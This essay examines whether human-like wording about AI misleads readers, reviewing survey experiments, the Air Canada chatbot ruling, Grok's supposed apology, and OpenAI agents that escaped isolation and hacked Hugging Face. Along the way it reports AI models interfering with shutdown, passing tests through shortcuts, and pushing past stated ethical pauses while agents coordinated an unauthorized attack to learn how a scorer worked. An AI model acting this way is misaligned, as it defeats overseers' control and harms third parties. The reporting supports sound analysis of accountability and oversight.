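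Palisade then tested more models with a wider range of prompts. Some, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, still sometimes interfered even when the instructions explicitly forbade it, in up to 97% of runs in one setting. The rates varied considerably with the wording and position of the instruction. Ambiguity therefore explains only some of the early results, and a general wish to survive does not explain why small changes in wording matter so much.

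Another experiment could help identify the goal by comparing shutdowns that interrupt a task with shutdowns after it is finished. A model that resisted only the interruptions would be acting to finish the task. If it also resisted when no work was left, self-preservation would be more plausible, though the model might still be continuing a familiar story about an AI that fears being switched off.

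### Rewriting the sentence about cheating

"The model decided to cheat on the test" can be rewritten for each sense of "decide".

| Sense | Rewritten sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The model returned code that passed the tests without doing the job. | The code, the tests and preferably the rate over many runs |
| Goal-based choice | The Assistant used a shortcut because it was aiming to pass the tests and expected the shortcut to work. | Tests showing that the code changes when the represented goal or the expected result changes |
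| Accountable choice | The model knew that the shortcut was against the rules, could have refused it, and is to blame for using it. | Evidence that it understood the rule, could act on it and can properly bear blame |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5's adding-up task, the selection sentence is plainly true. The goal-based sentence is plausible, because before writing the code, the model described the property of the test lists that its shortcut exploited. But this does not show that the description caused the choice. To test the goal-based sentence, researchers could tell the model that the final check would include lists without that property, or that an honest report of failure would count as success. If the shortcuts then became rare, the goal-based sentence would be well supported. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made shortcuts more common, but this does not show what the model was aiming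 for.

The sentence that holds people accountable lacks comparable support. The model could not meet the time limit honestly, but it could have reported that. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends wording that assigns agency to people rather than systems. A journalist following this advice could write that Anthropic's researchers set an impossible time limit and wrote tests that a shortcut could pass, and that Claude's output included such a shortcut. This version needs evidence of what the researchers did, which Anthropic has published.

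## Experiments on whether wording misleads readers

Bender and Inie advise writers to name the people behind a system partly because they expect readers to take mental words literally. This expectation is the third premise of the critics' argument, and researchers have tested it by describing the same kind of system to people in different ways and comparing what they then believe. Rewriting the verbs in whole articles has had little measurable effect. Changing a system's name or telling people outright that a chatbot cares about them has had a larger one.

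### Two versions of the same articles

In the most direct test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues recruited people in the United States online between January and May 2026, leaving out anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI. Each participant answered a survey, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and then answered a second survey. After exclusions, 815 participants remained.

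Some participants read about large language models in an explainer, a magazine feature and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. Others read about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The researchers wrote two versions of each set of articles. The anthropomorphic version used verbs associated with people and made the system the actor. The plainer version used more technical verbs or presented the system as a tool that somebody uses. For example, "the model thinks about the problem" could become "the model processes the problem".

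The surveys covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society. In the questions on responsibility, participants read short descriptions of incidents, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible.

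The anthropomorphic version made almost no difference to this ranking. If the critics are right, it should have moved the AI system up and the developer down. The table combines both technologies and shows the difference between the two versions' average changes in opinion.

| Outcome | Scale | Gap between the versions | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | Rank from 1 to 3 | Under 0.02 | 6.7 |
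| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | Rank from 1 to 3 | Under 0.02 | 6.4 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | Rank from 1 to 3 | Under 0.02 | 7.3 |
| Loss of human control | Five points | About 0.03 | 7.1 |
| Replacement of workers, six questions combined | 0 to 1 | About 0.01 | 9.2 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | Five points | About 0.03 | 8.0 |
| Overall effect on society | Five points | About 0.03 | 8.2 |

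The gaps are approximate because they come from rounded averages. The Bayes factor in the last column is

BF<sub>01</sub> = P(results | wording has no effect) / P(results | wording has some effect)

A Bayes factor of 7.3 means the results were about seven times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had an effect of a size the researchers thought plausible. Someone who initially thought an effect and no effect equally likely should end up about 88% confident that there was none (7.3 divided by 8.3). By convention, a factor between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive, above 3 is moderate evidence and above 10 is strong evidence.

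The researchers analysed 13 outcomes, counting the six questions about work separately. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of them and was inconclusive for the question about whether AI systems would become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, and for recommendation systems alone, on ten. The other results were inconclusive, and none gave even moderate evidence that wording mattered.

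Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers adopt the wording. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Readers of the anthropomorphic articles about language models did not increase their use of such phrases more than readers of the plainer ones. The evidence for no difference in this comparison was strong (Bayes factor of 18).

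### Could this experiment have detected an effect?

A null result would mean little if a single reading could not change people's opinions, so the researchers gave a fifth group of 97 people three unedited articles about the dangers of AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became 0.40 points more negative on the five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, so a single reading can clearly shift some opinions.

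However, the articles about danger did not clearly shift the responsibility rankings. The results favoured no change for the user and the developer, and were inconclusive for the AI system. Responsibility is the outcome that matters most to the critics, and the experiment doesn't show that any text could have changed the rankings. Articles about catastrophic risk perhaps give readers no reason to change their minds about who is responsible when a chatbot gets a restaurant's opening hours wrong. An article arguing that companies are responsible for their chatbots' mistakes would have been a better test.

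The dangers text may also have had more effect than the published analysis suggests. For loss of control, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. The earlier questions included the fairly uncontroversial claim that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included the claim that humans may become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the four main groups but by only 0.14 in the group that read about dangers, which suggests that this group had become more worried than the others. Hou and colleagues compared the group only with its own earlier answers and called the result inconclusive. The comparison between the two wordings avoids this problem because both sets of readers answered the same questions.

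Another issue is whether the edits changed only the anthropomorphism. In one version of the magazine feature, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do"; the other version has "the mechanisms behind them" instead. This edit is fairly clean because both versions express the same ignorance about the models, although the plainer one is vaguer about what remains unexplained.

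Other edits changed the substance. The plainer text on recommendation systems added that companies use them to influence what people buy, while the anthropomorphic version attributed that influence to the systems themselves. A sentence about stopping a superintelligence from "going rogue" became one about ensuring predictable and reliable outcomes, which sounds much less alarming. In the explainer, the statement that language models use deep learning to understand how words function together became a claim that deep learning lets *developers* understand this. The new claim fits poorly with the feature that follows, in which nobody fully understands the models.

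Differences like these would normally make an effect easier to find. In particular, the added mention of companies should have helped readers hold developers responsible. But the survey may have made an effect harder to find, because it used agent-like wording with everyone. Its incidents included a chatbot that "gives incorrect information", so even participants who had just read eight pages of careful prose answered questions in the usual agent-like wording.

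### What the null result rules out

The experiment makes a large immediate effect unlikely. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.07 of a place either way for the AI system's average place in the responsibility ranking, so a shift of more than about 0.08 of a place towards blaming the system is improbable. The average would have shifted by about that much if one reader in 12 had moved the system up one place in every incident.

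Smaller effects remain possible. A Bayes factor depends on the effect size assumed, and the researchers assumed typical effects of about one eighth of each scale's width. When they repeated the analysis for each technology with typical effects half that size, the evidence still favoured no effect for only two of the 13 outcomes for language models and three of the 13 for recommendation systems. It did not favour an effect for any outcome, so the data could not distinguish a very small influence from none.

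Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a small influence could still matter if millions of people read this kind of language every day. Their participants had also seen it long before the experiment, and 89% had used a chatbot. After years of exposure, reading eight pages with or without such language may change little. An experiment done in a single sitting can't show what would have happened if newspapers had avoided this wording from the start.

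### Choosing between invented products

Bender and Inie ran an earlier test with two colleagues, published in 2024 as *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. Both are prominent critics of human-like wording, so they are unlikely to have designed the test to show that such wording is harmless.

The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two drone systems or two online diagnosis services, and described each product in fewer than 80 words. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had a human-like description and the other had a plain one. The 954 participants said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

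Participants chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about personal trust, or 51%. They also chose it in 51% of choices about better output. If wording made no difference, chance alone would often produce a share this far from 50%. If the choices are treated as independent, the true share for personal trust is probably between just under 50% and about 52%.

Preferences varied by product, which the overall average does not show. In the first of two rounds, people preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, but plain descriptions of drones. The human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and assistants used words for cognition, which might have explained the preference. In the second round, the researchers used words for cognition to describe tutoring and shopping products instead, and the words had no clear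 effect. The human-like descriptions of personal assistants now presented them as agents, and people still preferred these descriptions when asked about personal trust. The preference for plain descriptions of drones disappeared. The type of product therefore seems to have mattered more than the kind of human-like wording, but the researchers made so many comparisons that a few of these differences probably arose by chance.

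Participants' comments suggest why wording had so little influence. Many distrusted both products and chose the one that would do less damage if it failed. One person was more willing to trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. Readers worried about a crash may not care much whether a lorry is said to "decide" on a route or "calculate" it.

### What a different name can do

Other researchers found larger effects when they changed only the name of a system. In *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms and asked what they associated with it. People thought "artificial intelligence" was more human-like than most of the other terms, including "computer program" and "automated system". They also thought it was more capable than a "decision support system" or a "sophisticated statistical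 model". The choice of term accounted for 14% of the variation in how human-like the system seemed and 18% in how capable it seemed.

The same participants then judged whether the system would do 13 tasks better or worse than a person, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. No other term's ratings differed significantly from those for "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues suggest that the direct comparison with people may have made participants treat every term as simply "not a human".

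In a second study, 622 people read about a system or a human manager that either assigned maintenance work to an employee or evaluated his phone calls with customers. People trusted the system less when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". The more human-like name therefore produced less trust than "algorithm" did, although critics of human-like language usually worry that it produces too much.

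Of the six system names, "sophisticated statistical model" received the most favourable ratings for evaluating Chris's calls and the least favourable for assigning his maintenance work. This gives some reason to doubt that renaming AI "Super Intelligence" will reliably improve the public's view of it, although Langer and colleagues did not test that name.

Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon reported a similar result from an earlier experiment in *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*. They tested how different terms affected the anxiety of 552 people, and found a more favourable attitude towards "computers" than towards "robots" or "new technologies".

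These studies recorded what people said about a system. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, also measured whether people followed its advice. They first asked 115 people which sources of advice they preferred, then randomly assigned 568 others to different terms. The tasks were predicting stock prices and judging romantic attraction. The measure, called weight of advice, is usually calculated as

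Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a share will cost $100, is advised that it will cost $140 and settles on $120. They moved $20 of the $40 toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it fully scores 1. People again favored the "algorithm" over the "chatbot", the name that suggests conversation, and gave its advice more weight on both kinds of task. The name therefore influenced what people did as well as what they said.

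Changing a name is a stronger intervention than changing a verb for two reasons. In Langer and colleagues' first study, the term was the only information people had, whereas Hou and colleagues' readers had pages of explanation. People also infer from a name what kind of thing they are dealing with. "Robot" suggests a body, and "chatbot" suggests a product made for conversation, so people may have good reason not to ask a chatbot about share prices. Some of the difference in how people respond to the names may therefore come from correct beliefs about products rather than a mistaken belief in machine minds.

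### "Trustworthy" and "reliable"

Adjectives can imply human qualities too. Some philosophers argue that it makes sense to rely on a machine but not to trust it, because trust assumes goodwill. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them about three situations in which AI assists a driver.

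The researchers had predicted that "trustworthy" would lead people to blame the AI less, but it did not. Average blame was 3.50 on a five-point scale in the "trustworthy" group and 3.52 in the "reliable" group. Ratings of the AI's accountability were 3.47 and 3.53. These results agree with Hou and colleagues' finding on responsibility, which came from an experiment with a different product and a different kind of wording.

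The label "trustworthy" did make people more likely to agree that automotive AI cares about their well-being. But the guidelines had told this group that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so participants may have been repeating the definition, and the result is not clear evidence for the critics. The label also made people more likely to expect the technology to be easy to learn. That result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and was one of eight tests on people's attitudes, so it could easily be chance.

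### Telling people that a chatbot cares

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment that people might take as proof that wording misleads users. Researchers at MIT and Arizona State University had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot had no motives, a second that it had good intentions and cared about the user, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3 and the other half to a version of ELIZA.

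Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was malicious. The "caring" group rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly, although every group used the same software. People who thought the chatbot was caring also wrote to it more positively, which made its replies more positive, and the difference grew as the conversation went on.

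This shows that a description can affect behaviour, but the researchers did not test the effect of verb choice. "This chatbot cares about you" is a claim about motives, and participants have good reason to believe it when it comes from the people running the experiment, who presumably know how the chatbot works. "The model decided to recommend a walk" tells the reader about the walk, and only the verb implies anything about the model's mind. Readers can take "decided" as shorthand, as they do when someone says that a car refused to start. They can't easily read an outright assurance that the software cares as shorthand. The closest real equivalent to that assurance is an advertisement that promises a caring companion.

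When told plainly that the chatbot had no motives, 79% of people accepted the statement, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to describe chatbots accurately. But every group was given some description of the chatbot, so we can't tell how many people would have thought it neutral if they had been told nothing.

### Descriptions and designs

Human-like design seems to have stronger effects than human-like description. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) summarises two experiments on design. Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features. Natarajan and Gombolay found that how human-like a robot seemed was among the strongest predictors of whether people trusted and obeyed it.

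Users encounter a product's design every time they use it, often while deciding whether to follow its advice. A newspaper's description reaches them at another time, if at all, and competes with what they have seen the product do. The MIT experiment supports this explanation to some extent, because the same statements about motives had more effect on people who talked to the GPT-3 chatbot than on those who talked to ELIZA. A claim that a chatbot cares is more convincing when the chatbot writes fluent, sympathetic replies. The flattering advice that influenced people in Cheng and colleagues' *Science* experiments also came from the chatbot itself.

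The comparison between description and design is indirect because the vehicle and robot studies involved different products and measures from the studies of articles. Some of the trust may also have been deserved, if the human-like features made the product easier to use. Results about design can't replace evidence about journalism, since people who trust a car more because it talks to them may not trust it more after reading that it "decided" to brake.

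### Whether plainer wording teaches readers about training

The critics also object that human-like wording keeps readers from learning how training and company decisions shape a system. None of these experiments measured whether a mechanistic text improves readers' understanding of training. Hou and colleagues gave their participants nine comprehension questions, mainly to exclude people who had not read carefully. The questions about language models covered details such as which kind of neural network the models use and which sentence about a fox served as an example. None covered who chooses the training data or who decides which answers score well.

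The exclusions are weak evidence that plain wording may have a drawback. The researchers kept 175 of the 200 people who read the anthropomorphic articles about language models, but only 162 of the 200 who read the plainer version. A difference this large would occur by chance about seven or eight times in 100, and there was almost no difference for recommendation systems. Still, sentences without an obvious actor may be harder to follow, and readers who give up on an article won't learn anything about training from it.

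Removing mental words also doesn't add the missing facts. Hou and colleagues tried to keep the information the same in both versions, which was right for a test of wording alone, so readers of the plainer articles learned little more than the others about who shapes a model. In the GPT-4o case, an equivalent edit would change "the model became a people-pleaser" to "the model's outputs became more agreeable". Neither sentence mentions OpenAI's new reward signal or its testers' doubts. A sentence that did would probably change whom readers hold responsible, even if it also called the model a people-pleaser.

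## Who is responsible when a model is said to act on its own

A writer can say "The chatbot gave a customer the wrong fare" without mentioning the airline that put the chatbot on its website or the manager who approved it. Critics of human-like wording consider this omission its most harmful effect. They argue that if writers keep making the system the subject of the sentence, readers will overlook the company and it will escape blame.

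The argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that sentences that describe a model as acting on its own leave people out, which anyone can check by reading them. The second is that readers therefore blame those people less. Hou and colleagues' experiment counts against this, at least for changes of verb. The third is that courts and regulators also become more lenient, which only their decisions can show.

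Writers often leave out the company's part, but they can do so without human-like verbs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) headed its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline contains no mental words and puts OpenAI first, but someone who read only the headline would think OpenAI was there to help. Mental verbs may also be less of a problem in the news than critics suppose. SciTechDaily quotes Mackiewicz, a researcher who studied these verbs in news writing and concluded that they attribute human traits to AI far less often than people might think.

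A sentence that blames something non-human doesn't always excuse the human behind it. "The dog bit the postman" doesn't mention the owner, but few people would conclude from it that the owner isn't responsible.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024.

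Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summarized this as in effect claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

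Air Canada used something close to the wording critics fear as a legal defence, and it lost. A single ruling from a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, and a better-prepared defendant might argue the point differently. But the case also suggests that human-like terms need not help the company. If a human clerk had given Moffatt the same advice, the airline would have faced much the same liability, since employers generally answer for what their staff tell customers. Comparing the chatbot to an employee therefore leads to the same result as calling it part of a website. To avoid liability, Air Canada needed the tribunal to treat the chatbot as somebody with no connection to the airline.

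### The apology that xAI never made

On 28 December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced a sexualised image of two young girls in response to a user's prompt. Ball (2026) reports in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that when Reuters asked xAI about the wider problem of such images, the press office sent its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Reuters' journalists also saw a post from Grok's account on X, which Grok had written after a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". The post expressed deep regret, blamed a failure in safeguards and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. The journalists apparently took it for a company statement.

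Reuters later amended its story and headline, but other outlets had already adapted them. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk’s Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". A line under The Guardian's headline read "xAI says it is working to improve systems after lapses in safeguards".

The Guardian's line is closer to what critics of human-like wording recommend, since it names the company and gives the chatbot no human verb. But it is more misleading than Newsweek's, because xAI had made no such statement. Newsweek at least connected the words with Grok. Both outlets wrongly treated a chatbot's output as evidence of what its maker thought or planned, and more careful verbs would not have corrected that. The writer Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines, called such framing a gift to technology companies that would rather not answer for their products. xAI benefited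 from it, since the press credited the company with regret and repairs it had not committed to.

Lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage made the same mistake in a complaint, described by Ball, that accuses Google of infringing copyright when it trained its Gemini models. As evidence, they quoted a reply in which Gemini "confirmed" that its training data included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. A person usually knows whether they have read a book, but a model has no list of its training documents, and "yes" is just a plausible answer. Google may well have used the novel, but Google's records or long exact quotations in Gemini's output would be much better evidence.

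### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because the software did something nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training new research models with reinforcement learning and intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service they shared. By late May, some agents had also reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access. The leaders who later handled the security response did not learn about the agents' message board.

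Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out the internal service. OpenAI's security team blocked one weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

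They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examine the agents' transcripts on its premises for a total of six days. It did not pay for the investigation but could remove non-public information from the report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that had nearly used up their working budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin those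 agents' own tasks. According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had answers the scorer would accept, but they had read a published description of the test and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. The agents spent days attacking another company to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

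OpenAI says it contributed in several ways. During training, its graders sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken or missing tools by unintended means, a form of reward hacking. The company also ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products, and its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the tests.

So far, state authorities have directed their investigations at OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Investigations are not judgments, but these give no support to the claim that talk of autonomous agents leads regulators to overlook the company.

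### The dispute over "agent civilizations"

Much of the public learned of these events from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His post of 29 August retold the two reports in "plain English", and he also read it out in a video, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026). He described three secret AI "civilizations", each wiped out and succeeded by the next. He wrote that agents "felt" time pass, became "giddy with excitement" and "died".

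Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called Dwarkesh Patel's account of OpenAI's agents "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reprints the core of his objection in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth holds that agents experience nothing and follow their code as water runs down a slope. He fears that Patel's language draws attention away from OpenAI's lax isolation and testing of the agents, that people will misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and that talk of dying agents will lead to calls for AI rights.

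Other critics were less sweeping. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who has advised the White House on AI, told people to read the post for its timeline but denied that the agents formed civilizations or had desires. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, objected to similar wording a day before Patel published. According to *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), she was responding to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written of agents "suiciding" for the swarm. Kasirzadeh wanted safety researchers to drop such loaded words and stay scientifically and philosophically rigorous.

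The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson makes the fullest version of the responsibility argument in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*. She complains that words like "conspiring" and "rogue" make it easy to forget that OpenAI had seen warning signs and failed to act on them. She also objects to calling AI companies "labs", which makes businesses seeking billions of dollars from investors sound like scientific institutions.

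Patel replied in a note added to the post that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention and collaboration when the behaviour was hard to understand without it. Henry Shevlin, another philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", since people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. An OpenAI researcher known as roon thought that avoiding anthropomorphism at all costs was now the greater danger, and that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future. Blaze Media's *Now they’re saying the AIs built ‘secret civilizations’* (2026) also quotes him defending the word "civilization", on the grounds that the agents developed technology together and engaged in forms of trade.

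Shevlin was replying to Matthew Kenney, who had written that human-like language shifts the blame from the company to an abstract entity. Shevlin's reply is about what people will expect the next system to do, not about blame, so he and Kenney could both be right. Hurley points out that the participants' employers don't explain the split. Shevlin and Kasirzadeh work for the same company, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of roon's company, insists that the technology is a tool.

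Seth's worry about misunderstanding the causes is the easiest to check, and it also applies to some of the plainer accounts. In Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan praised Patel's clarity but insisted that the agents were only finding the shortest path to passing their evaluation, as their makers had built them to do. But the shortest path was to submit the answers they already had. Explaining the extra days of hacking requires mentioning the agents' false information about the scorer, and "belief" is a natural word for it.

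Patel's words for feelings have no such support. Neither investigation tested whether the agents experienced anything, and an excited line in a chain of thought is weak evidence of excitement. "Civilization" has partial support, because the agents divided up work and helped each other. But "a group of agents sharing a message board" describes them without suggesting a society with a history and a way of life.

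Nobody has measured whether Patel's readers blame OpenAI less. In the experiments on wording, changing the name had larger effects than changing the verb, and "civilization" is a change of name. Patel did mention people, writing that humans remained "more-or-less in the dark about the scope of the conspiracy". That fits what OpenAI has said about its leaders. But Patel left out that a team saw some of the activity in May and that staff let the evaluation continue in June, the facts a reader would most need to judge the company.

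### Coordinated agents and missing safeguards

"The agents coordinated" is true in a sense that doesn't require the agents to have feelings. They changed what they did in response to each other's messages, and together they did things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. In one case, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

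"OpenAI's safeguards failed" is also true, but incomplete. The barrier meant to isolate the agents failed, and OpenAI had not switched on other safeguards for these tests. The company later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. It also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI produced both figures afterwards and had improved its monitoring in the meantime, so they may overstate how well its July safeguards would have worked. Even so, they suggest that the company had effective protection available and didn't use it, which makes it look worse than the word "failed" does.

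The two sentences belong in one report. Without the one about poor security, readers would not learn what OpenAI could have done. They also need the one about the agents, because otherwise they might think that repairing the faulty service would have been enough. OpenAI tried that in early July, and the agents had rebuilt their message board by the 8th. The company has since admitted that it did not then understand what the board implied for containment and alignment.

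This could be an example of the danger Shevlin describes, since the responders treated a problem with agent behaviour as an ordinary fault. However, the leaders of the response didn't know the board existed, so poor communication within OpenAI explains the response at least as much as a poor choice of concepts does.

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that in future investigations, independent researchers establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether agents colluded, which safeguards were active, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

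### Rules for journalists and lawmakers

The Associated Press (AP), whose Stylebook many newsrooms follow, has advised against human-like descriptions of AI for some time. *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir) announced guidance that told journalists to avoid gendered pronouns for AI systems and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. The May 2026 edition added an entry on "AI agent". According to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026), the term means a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and writers should explain the specific use. The phrase "on behalf of" is helpful because it makes a reporter ask whose agent the system is.

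In September 2026 the AP went further, warning that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. The AP said journalists should instead explain what a system does and how well, who built it and whom it could affect. This recommendation is good advice for almost any story, and would have led a reporter to ask who had written Grok's apology and on whose instructions.

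The first part lists "feel", which concerns experience, with "want" and "understand", which people also use for what a system can do and what its behaviour depends on. A journalist who applied it strictly could get the Hugging Face story wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) used the subheading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". That agrees with the AP's position, since a system that understands nothing can't know it is hacking. A month later, OpenAI published a chain of thought in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued towards its goal. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had identified the activity as unethical and outside their task before joining in. This doesn't show that the agents understood wrongdoing as a person does. But readers should know that some agents produced the objection themselves and carried on, because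 the subheading suggests that a clearer instruction would have been enough.

In her Columbia Journalism Review column, Anika Collier Navaroli argues against the phrase "going rogue" with a story about a child who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment, she writes, only that the child was good at recognising patterns and highly motivated. The comparison makes the event sound less like science fiction, but it still likens the software to a person, in this case a motivated child, and it makes the event sound harmless.

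Lawmakers have a stronger reason than journalists to be strict about wording, because a court may have to decide what each word covers. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (May 2026) objects to statutes that say a tool "makes" consequential decisions. It recommends verbs such as "detect", "score" and "rank" for systems, and would reserve "decide" for a person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. Of the senses of "decide" distinguished earlier, this keeps accountable choice and drops selection and goal-based choice. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", a law could specify which contractor deploys the face-matching algorithm, who trained it, and what threshold it uses.

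Precise wording also makes specifications easier to test. An agency that orders a system to "see an apple" has no clear way to reject a bad one, but it can enforce an error rate under stated lighting. Brookings is less convincing when it suggests that loose wording dilutes accountability in practice, since it acknowledges that many state laws already name who must test and monitor a system. It claims only that precision can improve results "at the margin".

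### Three phrases rewritten

The table applies these rules to Newsweek's headline about Grok, a Fortune headline from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), and a policy phrase that Brookings criticises. Brookings gives no setting for the phrase, so the loan example is invented.

| Original | Rewritten | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk’s Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls | xAI Has Not Explained Why Its Chatbot Made Sexualised Image of Young Girls | Drops an apology that no person made and shows that the company has not answered | The user who asked for the image |
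| OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face | Reports Describe OpenAI Security Failures Behind Hugging Face Breach | Puts OpenAI's failures in the headline | The fact that OpenAI's own software carried out the attack, and that nobody had told it to |
| AI makes a decision | A lender uses a system's score to decide on a loan | Identifies who has to answer for the result | Loans that the software grants or refuses with nobody looking at the score |

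The change greatly improves the Grok headline and loses little. An editor with more room could add "at User's Request" so that readers know two parties besides the software were involved.

Applying the rules to the Hugging Face headline removes its warning. "Rogue" is vague and suggests a rebel, but readers learn from it that the software acted outside anyone's instructions. The rewritten version could describe a break-in by ordinary criminals who took advantage of OpenAI's carelessness. Axios' real headline, "OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach", also omits the software's role. A better version would be "OpenAI Missed Signs That AI Agents Were Escaping Its Tests Before They Hacked Hugging Face". It is longer, and some critics may find "escaping" too human, although the word is also used for gas leaking from pipes. But readers learn what the company did wrong and what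 the agents did unexpectedly.

The rewritten phrase about loans could create a loophole. If a law applies only when a lender uses a score to decide, a lender whose software refuses applications automatically might argue that nobody there decided anything. The original wording covered that case. A drafter could close the loophole by stating that a lender decides whenever it uses a score or lets one take effect without review. This keeps Brookings' rule, since letting the score take effect is something the institution does.

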